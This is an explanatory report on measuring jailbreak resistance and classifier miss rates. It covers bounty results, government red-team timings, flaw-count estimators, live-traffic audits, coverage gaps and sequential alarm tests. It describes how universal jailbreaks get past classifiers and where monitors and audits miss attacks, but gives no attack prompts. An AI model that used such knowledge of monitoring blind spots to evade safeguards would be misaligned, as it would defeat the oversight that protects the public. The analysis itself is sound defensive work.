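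Anthropic then built a practical version to block information about chemical weapons and tested it automatically. Jailbreak attempts unlike those used in training succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. These small increases were measured on a different system from the one that withstood more than 3,000 hours of human attack, so a developer can't present the two results as describing one safeguard.

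Human attackers tested the practical designs later. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems. The first is an implementation of the original design that refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The second uses a single "exchange" classifier to evaluate each answer together with the request. The third saves money by using a small classifier to screen everything and a larger one to examine whatever the small one flags. The fourth, the production system, replaces the small classifier with an even cheaper check on the model's internal activity. A jailbreak counts as a high-risk find if it elicits answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

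| System | Red-team queries | High-risk finds | Finds per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 |

The strict version of the design had survived the first bounty, but testers found four universal jailbreaks for the practical version. They reported spending an average of 27 hours on the work. The only universal jailbreak found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

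The person who made the only high-risk find against the production system spent 30 hours on it, but everyone who attacked the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total. One find in 1,736 hours gives a lower bound of about 366 hours on the average effort for a high-risk find. No one found a universal jailbreak, which gives a lower bound of about 580 hours on the average effort to find one. A developer that reports only the successful searcher's hours can make its safeguard look much weaker than it is, or stronger if only the most patient people succeed.

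The finds per query fall from each system to the next, but the numbers are small. The original design and the production system had 14 high-risk finds between them. If both were equally hard to break per query, the production system would have at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the programme before testing the last two systems, replacing half of the target questions, giving participants practice questions and raising the top reward to $35,000. The improvement is probably real, since three newer systems all did better than the original, but the bounties don't measure it precisely.

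The two-stage system is the best example of how a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. Bounty participants sent it 569,000 queries without finding one. Experts working outside the bounty then found several, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### How long government experts need

AISI's experts have attacked the safeguards of many leading companies and timed how long it took to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one. The experts broke the earlier system with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new attack for the later one. By the time the report was published, AISI had found universal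 jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

Xander Davies, who leads the AISI red team, calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric". A single timing can depend heavily on luck. If every hour of searching has the same chance of success, there is about a 2% chance that the later of two equally strong systems will take at least 42 times as long to break. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement from 10 minutes to seven hours, but AISI chose this pair to illustrate progress, and the true ratio could be far from 42.

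Improvements in one area may not carry over to another. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team took about five hours to break a model's safeguards against biological misuse, but about 10 minutes to break the same model's safeguards against other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took 30 minutes to break and others took five hours. He attributes the gains in resistance mainly to deliberate investment in safeguards. In a public competition, AISI found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable successor will be harder to break.

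The newest timings are for cyberattack requests, so they can't be added to the biology series. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* also gives about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI has tested more recent models, but not always their safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI disabled the safeguards when it tested the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra, so this test didn't produce a new jailbreak time.

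AISI's testers have also had help that an outside attacker would not get. In 2025 OpenAI said that, for tests of its biology safeguards, it had given the institute unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without certain safeguards, internal policy documents and the written reasoning of the monitors that were meant to catch the testers. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that others could be tested separately. An equally skilled attacker without this help would probably need longer, and AISI expects a novice to need much longer still. This works in the developer's favour, because a threshold that holds against a team with these advantages should hold against most other people.

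### Repairs before release

Outside testing also lets developers fix weaknesses before they release a model. Davies says that his team found and reported several attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's classifiers, and worked with the companies to fix them. Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of Anthropic's system.

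After a repair, hours spent attacking the old version no longer count fully as evidence, and neither do clean test prompts. OpenAI made several updates to its safeguards after AISI broke GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a version that OpenAI did not release. The repairs may have raised the effort needed to, say, 60 hours, or they may have blocked one jailbreak and left similar ones open.

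Tests of the next model, GPT-5.6, suggest that the second possibility deserves attention. According to the security company Penligent's summary of the system card (OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests), AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model used tools, and did not appear to reduce its skill. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

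For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that the new model resists them, and began a new wave of automated attacks. It also promises a rapid-response programme that works around the clock on new findings. Rerunning old attacks is a sensible way to check whether an update has weakened a safeguard, but it doesn't show how much effort it would take to find the next jailbreak.

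### When nobody claims the prize

If nobody successfully claims a bounty, the safeguard may be strong, the searchers may have been weak, or someone may have found a jailbreak and not reported it. The developer can tell these explanations apart only if it knows something about who searched.

Suppose the developer of the biology classifier thinks there is a 50% chance that its safeguard is weak, meaning that a skilled person would need 100 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. Otherwise, the safeguard is strong enough that nobody will find one during the bounty. Participants spend 1,000 hours searching, and nobody claims the prize.

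| Who spent the 1,000 hours | Skilled hours | Chance of no claim if the safeguard is weak | Chance that it is weak, given no claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 specialists, 50 hours each | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 500 people, 2 hours each, of whom 10 have the skill | 20 | 82% | 45% |

The developer can almost rule out a weak safeguard if it used the specialists but has learned almost nothing if it used the crowd, even though it could report 500 participants and 1,000 hours in either case. The result also depends on whether participants report the jailbreaks they find. If each specialist who found one had only a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance of no claim from a weak safeguard would rise from 0.005% to 0.7%, about 150 times as high.

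The size of the prize limits how long people will search for a jailbreak. For a specialist who can earn $150 an hour elsewhere, a $15,000 prize covers at most 100 hours of work and a $35,000 prize at most 233, and only if the specialist is certain to win. To test a threshold of 1,000 hours, the developer would have to offer at least $150,000 or pay testers for their time instead of their results. Anthropic's first bounty paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of participants' work. Some experts will take part out of curiosity or for the reputation, but a malicious attacker might value a working jailbreak at far more than the prize.

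A developer could check its searchers by including an older safeguard whose weaknesses it already knows. If they break the old safeguard in about the expected time but fail to break the new one, that failure is stronger evidence that the new one is robust. Anthropic's results approximate this check. Participants in its later bounties found universal jailbreaks for two of the systems, so the lack of reported ones for the production system is some evidence of its robustness. That evidence is limited, however, because experts did break the two-stage system.

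FAR.AI's public ranking measures in dollars how much effort it takes to jailbreak a model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost for those models above $14,200.

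AISI had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol's model family in every round of testing before launch. That is compatible with FAR.AI's finding, because OpenAI had patched the jailbreaks that AISI reported, and FAR.AI deliberately used a basic set of publicly documented techniques, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". FAR.AI's results are strong evidence that Grok and Gemini would fail a threshold of even $1,000. For the other two models, the results show that a basic search costing $14,200 was not enough, but they do not show what a skilled team could do with the same money.

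### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

If new flaws turn up less often as a bounty continues, a developer may hope that few remain. Statisticians have methods for this kind of estimate, which they developed to count words and animals.

The Good-Turing estimate grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. It gives the chance that the next find will be new. If searchers have made *n* finds in total, and *f*₁ is the number of flaws that exactly one of them has found, then

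chance that the next find is new ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Suppose a bounty receives 20 valid reports that describe 12 different flaws. Eight flaws appear in one report each, two appear in two each, and two appear in four each. The chance that the next report describes a new flaw is about 8/20, or 40%. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of flaws still missing as *f*₁² / (2*f*₂), where *f*₁ is the number of flaws found exactly once and *f*₂ is the number found exactly twice. Here the estimate is 64/4, or 16 missing flaws, compared with the 12 found so far.

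Developers can use capture-recapture, a method from ecology, to estimate how many flaws testing has missed. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in the next catch are marked. A developer can do the same with two red teams that search separately. If one team finds *n*₁ flaws, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* are common to both, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*. For example, if the teams find 12 and 10 flaws, with four in common, the estimated total is 30. They have found 18 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain to be found.

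Both methods require data on how often different people found the same flaw, which the counts of 13, 2, 5 and 1 in Anthropic's four bounties don't provide. Bounties are also poor at collecting this data. If only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, others have no reason to report it again, so every flaw appears to have been found only once and the Good-Turing estimate stays near 100% however thorough the search has been. Fixing a flaw also prevents anyone from finding it again, so both teams have to search the same frozen version. A developer can arrange that before release, but not while the safeguard is protecting real users.

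A deeper problem is that capture-recapture assumes the two teams search independently and every flaw is about equally easy to find. Red teams read the same papers and try the same things first, so they find the same easy flaws. This makes *m*, the number of flaws both teams find, too large and the estimated total too small. If the developer assigns one team to long conversations and the other to short ones, they will find almost none of the same flaws and the estimate will be too high. A developer that wants a useful estimate should let both teams search everywhere and treat the result as a minimum for the number of flaws that similar searchers can find.

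The Good-Turing estimate has a similar limit, because it is valid only if the next find comes from the same kind of search as the earlier ones. If every new report to a bounty repeated an old one, the estimate would fall close to zero, but an expert with better tools could still find something new on the first day. The rate of finds may also fall only because participants have become bored. A falling rate is better evidence when the developer measures finds per hour of skilled search, as it would for an effort threshold, and when the people still searching are at least as good as those who started.

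For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the number of remaining flaws may matter less than how hard they are to find. An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, so reducing the total from 30 to 12 helps only if the remaining 12 are harder to find. FAR.AI's search found 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. With that many available, fixing them one at a time would barely change the effort needed to find another.

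### Attackers who adapt

Defences have often passed their designers' tests and then failed against attackers who adapted to them. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this pattern at the start of their paper. Their results fit it, as do those of AISI, which had broken every system it had tested.

This objection is strongest against tests with a fixed set of attacks, such as the one that found a jailbreak success rate below 5% for Anthropic's practical classifiers. It is weaker against bounties, where participants can learn from each refusal and change their approach. But they do this for only a few weeks, for a limited prize, and with the tools available that year. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks, and he expects this to continue.

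A claim that nobody can break a safeguard is therefore not credible on present evidence. An effort threshold is easier to meet, because it requires only that a given kind of attacker would need a given amount of effort to break the safeguard. AISI's results show that safeguards can raise this effort from minutes to hours, even when they all eventually fail. Whether hours are enough depends on the harm the developer is trying to prevent. The biology classifier, for example, would fall far short of its 100-hour threshold if a skilled team could find a universal jailbreak in seven hours.

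The effort needed to break a safeguard can also fall suddenly after release. It took seven hours to discover a jailbreak, but anyone who learns of it afterwards can use it with almost no effort, much like the expert who needed 10 minutes to break a system with a weakness that was already public. An effort figure therefore holds only until someone shares a working jailbreak or better tools make the search easier. To keep the figure current, the developer has to repeat the search with new people and tools, and look for successful attacks in its own traffic between searches.

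## Measuring a safeguard on live traffic

Once a model is in use, its developer can easily measure the classifier's false alarms, because staff can read the blocked conversations and count the harmless ones. The developer has to search for harmful conversations that the classifier missed, because they sit unmarked in the logs among millions of ordinary ones.

The number of blocked attacks is a poor substitute for the miss rate. If a classifier used to catch 1,000 harmful conversations a day and now catches 500, half the attackers may have given up, or half may have found wording that the classifier misses.

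### What a random audit can rule out

The most direct way to find misses is to have people read unflagged conversations picked at random. For example, a service might have 10 million conversations a day, where each conversation counts as one attempt. The classifier flags 10,000 of them, and reviewers confirm that 1,000 of those are harmful. The reviewers also read 10,000 random unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful.

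By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of the 9.99 million unflagged conversations could still be harmful, or about 3,000 a day. The classifier catches 1,000 a day, so its miss rate could be as high as 3,000 out of 4,000, or 75%.

To meet a 1% limit, a classifier that catches 1,000 harmful conversations a day can miss only about ten. Ten out of 10 million daily conversations is one in a million, so to show that the classifier meets the limit, reviewers would have to read about 3 million conversations and find no harmful ones. At two minutes each, that would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working full time for a year. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the harmful conversations they read, they would have to read 5 million.

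The developer could spread the work out and read 10,000 conversations a day for 300 days. The result would be an average over ten months, during which the developer may have replaced the classifier several times.

Random audits work much better for common kinds of misuse than for dangerous biology requests, which take many more audits because they are so rare. If the same service caught 100,000 scam conversations a day and could accept a 10% miss rate, about 2,700 clean audits would be enough.

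A random audit is useful because it doesn't depend on guessing what the misses look like. It can still undercount them, because reviewers may not recognise a disguised request, and someone who spreads a project over several accounts may never have a conversation that looks dangerous by itself.

### Reading the riskiest conversations first

A developer can reduce the work by reading more of the conversations most likely to be harmful. Suppose an automatic score that takes little compute ranks the unflagged conversations by how closely they resemble dangerous biology, and every miss falls in the top 1%, about 100,000 conversations a day. Ten misses among 100,000 is one in 10,000, so about 30,000 audits that find no misses, instead of 3 million, are enough to support the 1% limit.

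The saving depends entirely on the assumption about where the misses are. If only half of them fall in the top 1%, the developer has to show that this group contains at most five, which takes up to 60,000 audits that find no misses. If a new jailbreak gives dangerous conversations ordinary scores, the misses will be in the other 99%, and auditing the top 1% will not find them. Checking the other 99% by random sampling would again take about 3 million audits.

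A check that takes less work uses misses the developer already knows about. For example, if bounty participants reported 50 conversations that got past the classifier, and 48 of them rank in the top 1%, the 95% lower bound on the share of misses that rank there is about 88%. The number of clean audits needed then rises only to about 34,000. This holds only if real attackers' successes resemble those of bounty participants.

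Reading some of the low-risk conversations is therefore worthwhile too. When the sampling rates differ, the developer has to weight each miss by one divided by the chance that its conversation was selected. If reviewers read 30,000 of the 100,000 riskiest conversations, each miss they find represents about 3.3 misses. If they also read 10,000 of the other 9.9 million, each miss in that group represents about 990. Finding a single miss in the low-risk group would raise the estimated miss rate to about 50%. That estimate would be very uncertain, but still a good reason to stop trusting the score.

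Anthropic monitors how its models behave when its own staff use them, and samples some classes of traffic more heavily than others. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company samples one class at 0.2% and inconsistently samples traffic outside the listed classes at 0.02%. Automatic filters then pass about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. At those rates, each problem found would represent 500 in the first group and 5,000 in the second, before allowing for cases that the filters wrongly discard.

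### A slower, stronger classifier

A classifier that blocks answers in real time has to be fast and use little compute. An offline monitor can be larger and slower because it checks conversations after the user has received the answers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes using such monitors to estimate how often attackers get past the real-time classifiers and to measure false alarms. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They are meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

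An offline monitor can check all 10 million conversations, but it also misses some harmful ones. Suppose it flags some conversations that the real-time classifier let through, and reviewers confirm that 20 of them are harmful. If the monitor detects 95% of harmful conversations, the real-time classifier missed about 21, a miss rate of 2.1%. But the developer probably measured that 95% on ordinary harmful requests, not on requests that another classifier had already missed. If the monitor detects only 30% of those, the real-time classifier missed about 67, a miss rate of 6.3%.

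The developer therefore has to test the monitor on requests known to have gotten past the real-time classifier. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a plan to do this with traffic from the company's bounty, although this leaves out attacks that bounty participants haven't thought of. Anthropic published both of its reports when it introduced the safeguards, so neither gives a miss rate from live use.

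### Planted tests and repeated attacks

A developer can also plant its own harmful requests in live traffic, sent from accounts that look like ordinary customers'. It knows in advance which requests the classifier should stop, so it doesn't need reviewers to find the misses. If the classifier missed none of about 300 planted requests in a day, that would support an upper limit of 1% on its miss rate for one product that day, but only for the kinds of requests planted. Ten products would need 3,000 requests a day, far fewer than 3 million audits.

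Planted tests are good at detecting parts of a safeguard that have stopped working. They go through the same software as a customer's request, so they can show that somebody has switched off a classifier or that flagged conversations never reach the reviewers. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

However, planted tests measure only the attacks that the developer knows how to write, so they usually underestimate the miss rate. They are also unreliable if the system treats test accounts differently from other accounts. An internal label that exempts an account from blocking would make every test fail, while a label that triggers extra checks would hide real failures. The developer also has to keep planted requests out of the classifier's training data.

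Developers can compare versions of a classifier by running the same set of attacks on each new one. Since the prompts stay the same, a change in the result comes from the classifier and not from easier or harder prompts. Anthropic made this kind of comparison with attacks that had succeeded against an early version of its classifiers. An older system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack blocked 93.1% of them, and the version Anthropic was preparing to release blocked 98.3%. This is good evidence of progress against those attacks, though not against newer ones.

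A fairer test is to train the classifier on older attacks and measure it on later ones. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from human attackers into an earlier and a later half. It had a language model write variations on the earlier attacks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. However, the false alarm rate on a set of difficult but legitimate biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Both halves also came from the same testing programme, so many of the later attacks were probably similar to earlier ones. Attacks by new people after release could succeed more often than 0.53% of the time.

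### Reports from outside

Developers learn about some misses only when someone outside the company reports them. In addition to its bounty, Anthropic pays specialist firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. One such report can show that a safeguard has failed, even if every internal measurement looks fine.

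Reports of jailbreaks don't show how often a safeguard fails, because people who sell or use a jailbreak have good reason not to report it. When the developer receives a report, it can search its stored conversations for other uses of the same jailbreak, which gives a rough count of how often that one weakness was exploited.

Anthropic could partly check one of its forecasts this way. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to generally be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At the upper end, that is 73 days a year. If every attacker used a working jailbreak on those days, the average miss rate would be about 20%, far above a 1% threshold. Anthropic considers this tolerable because it thinks an attacker would need the model's help repeatedly for weeks or months, and most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. These jailbreaks would matter much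 more if an attacker could get everything useful in a day. To check the forecast, Anthropic has to know when each jailbreak became available, but a jailbreak may circulate for some time before the company hears of it.

Developers also publish accounts of misuse they have found. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) reports five case studies of people who used Anthropic's models in ways that could support biological weapons development. These cases show that the company catches some misuse, but they can't show what share it misses, because they include only misuse it caught. None of the biological cases involved Claude Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. Better safeguards on those models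 could explain this, but so could fewer users or better-hidden misuse.

The cases also show why live traffic is hard to label. Capital FM quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as calling the situation "incredibly nuanced", because nobody announces that they want to build a weapon. The same knowledge may help one person make a weapon and another develop a vaccine. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a conversation was harmful. With a limit of ten misses a day, a few such disagreements could decide whether the classifier passes.

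### Measuring coverage

An estimate of how many harmful requests a classifier misses doesn't include requests that it never reads. Developers therefore also need to track coverage, the share of requests the classifier reads, separately for each product and type of customer, because an average of 99.9% could hide a small product with no protection.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* system card, a safety report from July 2025, reports that automatic protections cover 100% of the product's live traffic. It also gives a "system reliability" above 99.9% for each of the two monitors. If that means a monitor may fail to run on up to 0.1% of requests, those failures alone could use up a tenth of a 1% allowance.

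Developers leave some gaps in their safeguards on purpose. Anthropic exempts some customers from its real-time classifiers if they have a legitimate need and pass a manual check, and it monitors how they use the model. When it launched ASL-3, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the protections were designed for a wider range of weapons. Anthropic reported that its real-time classifiers were consistent on other companies' platforms, but that offline monitoring had some technical differences. A developer can list gaps like these and check that something else covers each one.

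Developers need to measure a safeguard separately in each language. A classifier may run on every conversation in both English and Swahili but miss a much larger share of the dangerous requests in Swahili. Coverage would be 100% in both languages, so the developer has to compare miss rates, for instance by planting translations of the same requests.

Unintended gaps are more dangerous, and Anthropic disclosed a large one in August 2026. From May 2025 until April 2026, its biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of the firms could not have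 screened out even fairly unskilled attackers.

A setting meant only for internal use caused the gap by switching off both the blocking and the logging, so a coverage figure based on the classifier's own log would have missed it. To find such a gap, a developer has to compare the number of conversations the classifier has judged with total traffic counted from an independent source, such as billing or computing records. Planted requests from an ordinary contractor's account would also have revealed this gap on the first day.

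Both checks work only if somebody thinks to include the platform. In May 2025, the month the gap opened, Anthropic promised to keep an inventory of its deployed models and to test whether its safeguards performed consistently across products. But its February 2026 risk report did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk. A developer that starts its inventory from a list of products can easily leave out contractors, researchers and test systems, because they aren't customers. The developer would do better to start from every computer that runs the model and find out who can send requests to each one.

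An outside tip revealed another problem on the same platforms. Some contractors had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was running without biology classifiers that block answers.

After finding the main gap, Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything people had written on the platforms during those eleven months. The Next Web and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026) both report that it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate tests of the model's safety. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

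The review indicates that widespread, obvious misuse is unlikely. It is weaker evidence about a few careful attackers, because it depends on how many harmful conversations Claude Sonnet 5 would have missed. Reading another 10,000 exchanges at random would barely have helped. Even if none were harmful, there could still have been about 40,000 harmful exchanges among 133 million. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also concluded that it is now more likely that similar problems exist without its knowledge.

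### Privacy and deleted records

Auditing live traffic means reading people's private conversations. In the example of 10 million conversations, the developer's staff would have to read about 3 million harmless ones to support a 1% limit. Many users would object to that, and some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their requests. Anthropic's offline monitoring of harmful use is "subject to retention and privacy constraints".

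Restricting access to even a small part of the traffic can prevent an audit from showing that a safeguard meets its limit. If reviewers may not read 10% of the conversations, a million a day go unchecked. The 1% limit allows only about ten misses a day across the whole service, and even a perfect audit of the other 90% can't rule out that the unread million contain more than ten. The customers who keep their records private may be trustworthy, but the developer can't establish that by auditing other customers.

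A developer can protect privacy by having an offline monitor read everything and show staff only the conversations it flags. Staff then see far fewer private conversations, but nobody checks what the monitor misses. If the developer deletes the text soon afterwards, nobody can check later either. Planted tests avoid this problem because they contain no customer data, so they are especially useful for products where audits are impossible.

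Deletion also limits what a developer can learn later. Anthropic could review eleven months of contractor traffic because it still had the conversations. If it had deleted them after 30 days, only about 9% would have remained. Similarly, when someone reports a jailbreak that has been in use for months, the developer can search only the records it still has.

A common compromise is to keep flagged conversations longer than unflagged ones. This is reasonable for investigating attackers, but it biases any test later built from the stored records. Those records will contain mostly attacks that the classifier caught, so the classifier will do well on the test no matter how many attacks it missed.

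### What developers have published

Developers' published figures are strongest for the things that are easy to observe. Cunningham and colleagues measured how often a version of Anthropic's classifiers refused live traffic. Figures for harmful requests that get through come mostly from test sets:

| What the figure describes | Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by a version of Anthropic's original classifier design | 0.073% of traffic | Live traffic |
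| High-risk conversations on Anthropic's feedback platforms | 1,197 flagged among about 133 million exchanges | Live traffic, reviewed later with the classifiers off |
| Known jailbreaks blocked by Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers | 99.7% | Test set built from 25 biology questions |
| Earlier successful attacks blocked by the same classifiers | 98.3% | Test set from a bounty |
| Biology content recognised by OpenAI's topic classifier | 96.0% | Test set designed to represent live traffic |
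| Dangerous biology content recognised by OpenAI's reasoning monitor | 83.8% | Test set of difficult cases |

Anthropic's 99.7% figure comes from about 10,000 examples, but these are about 400 variations on each of only 25 questions. If the correlation between variations of the same question were 0.2, the set would be equivalent to about 124 independent prompts. Even a perfect result on 124 prompts could not show that the miss rate was below 2.4%. The classifiers also blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of two public sets of biology questions. These sets deliberately leave out the most dangerous material, and the classifiers aren't supposed to block everything in them, so the lower rates are less worrying than they look.

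Anthropic didn't set a numerical threshold for any of these results. It argued that the risk of AI-assisted weapons is too uncertain to support a precise target, and aimed instead to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely attacks. This approach is honest about the uncertainty, but an outsider can't tell whether a fall from 98% to 95% would be a breach. The company's own policy at the time required it to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within an accepted range of risk. The report lists what Anthropic will monitor, such as public jailbreaks and differences between products, but for most of these it doesn't give a figure that would require action.

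OpenAI published figures for two monitors that work in sequence on ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. A fast classifier decides whether content concerns biology, and if it does, a slower reasoning model decides whether it is dangerous enough to block. OpenAI set the fast classifier to recognise at least 95% of biology content, and on the test it recognised 96.0%, a measure known as recall. About 26% of the content it flagged was not about biology, which does little harm because the reasoning model then checks it.

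The reasoning model had a recall of 83.8% on hard cases that biology experts had labelled, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. About 35% of its flags were wrong. The system blocks dangerous content only if both monitors recognise it, so multiplying their recalls gives a combined recall of about 80%, or a miss rate of 20%. This is only a rough illustration, because the tests used different material and the harder set was meant to make the reasoning model fail. The model being monitored also refuses many dangerous requests before the monitors have to act. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside review, called the protections moderately robust but warned that sophisticated users might succeed more often than the tests suggest.

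The 96.0% recall comes closest to a measurement on live traffic, but OpenAI calculated it with synthetic labels, which are assigned by software rather than by people. If the labelling software and the classifier miss the same disguised biology content, the test will count that content as correctly ignored, and the true recall will be lower than 96.0%. Experts could measure the difference by labelling a sample of a few thousand cases.

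Newer models have brought safeguards for different kinds of misuse, and the old figures don't apply to them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for a high level of cyber capability. A monitor's recall for biology doesn't show how well it recognises cyberattacks, which can look almost identical to legitimate security work. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set its classifiers to block more borderline requests than they do for other models, accepting more false alarms. This should reduce misses among borderline requests, but it may do little against a jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look clearly harmless.

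Changes to a model can also weaken its monitor, even if the monitor stays the same. When FAR.AI tested ChatGPT Agent, it found that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, and it considered this reliance a possible single point of failure. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, which suggests that developers have to measure their monitors' effectiveness again for each new model.

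## Detecting a breach over time: alarms, error rates and delay

Suppose the developer of the biology classifier gets 30 labelled harmful attempts from its live traffic every day, each marked as stopped or missed. It wants an alarm that goes off if the miss rate rises above the 0.5% measured at release. The alarm should go off soon after a breach begins, but rarely when nothing is wrong, because staff who investigate repeated false alarms will start to ignore the alarm.

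### Checking an ordinary interval every day

If a developer recalculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval every day and raises an alarm when it no longer contains 0.5%, false alarms become likely over time. Each interval has a 5% chance of leaving out the true rate even if nothing has changed. If each check uses fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% in 14 checks and 79% in 30.

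Pooling all the data collected so far makes false alarms less likely, because successive intervals share most of their data and tend to be right or wrong together, but the risk still grows with repeated checks. With large, equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten checks, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that this chance approaches 100% if the checks go on forever. The interval keeps narrowing as data accumulate, and random variation in the average eventually makes it miss the true value.

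Companies that run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a web page on real visitors, met this problem early because their staff watch results during the test. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) calls ordinary intervals "wholly unreliable" for people who make decisions as results come in. Adobe now sells an experimentation service built on methods that allow continuous checking, which Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*.

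A developer could keep its ordinary confidence intervals and make each check stricter. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) examines this option. One scheme divides a total error of 5% among all future checks, giving the *i*-th check a share proportional to 1/*i*². The first check gets about 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. The total stays under 5%, but later checks raise an alarm only on overwhelming evidence, because the scheme doesn't account for how much the checks overlap. In the paper's simulations, bounds designed for continuous checking were tighter than this scheme's.

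### Tests that stay valid at every look

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new case, with a 95% chance that they all contain the true value. With ordinary 95% intervals, the 95% chance applies to each check separately. The intervals in a confidence sequence are wider, but the developer can check as often as it likes and stop at any time.

An e-process is a way to build such guarantees, and it works like a gambler's bankroll. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the miss rate is at most 1%. The bets are set so that, if the claim is true, the bankroll isn't expected to grow. Ville's inequality implies that the bankroll then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, and in general at most an *α* chance of ever reaching 1/*α* dollars. If the bankroll reaches $20, the developer can reject the claim, no matter how many times it has checked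 the results.

For the biology classifier, the gambler could bet on a miss rate of 2%. Each miss multiplies the bankroll by 0.02/0.01, or 2, and each stopped attempt multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 1. If the true rate has been 2% since the first case, the bankroll reaches $20 after roughly 770 cases.

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply this reasoning to a deployed model whose error rate may have risen by more than some tolerance. Their test has three steps:

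1. Before release, calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate, with a chance *δ*₁ of being wrong.
2. After each labelled case in use, calculate a lower bound on the current error rate from a confidence sequence, with a chance *δ*₂ of ever being wrong.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

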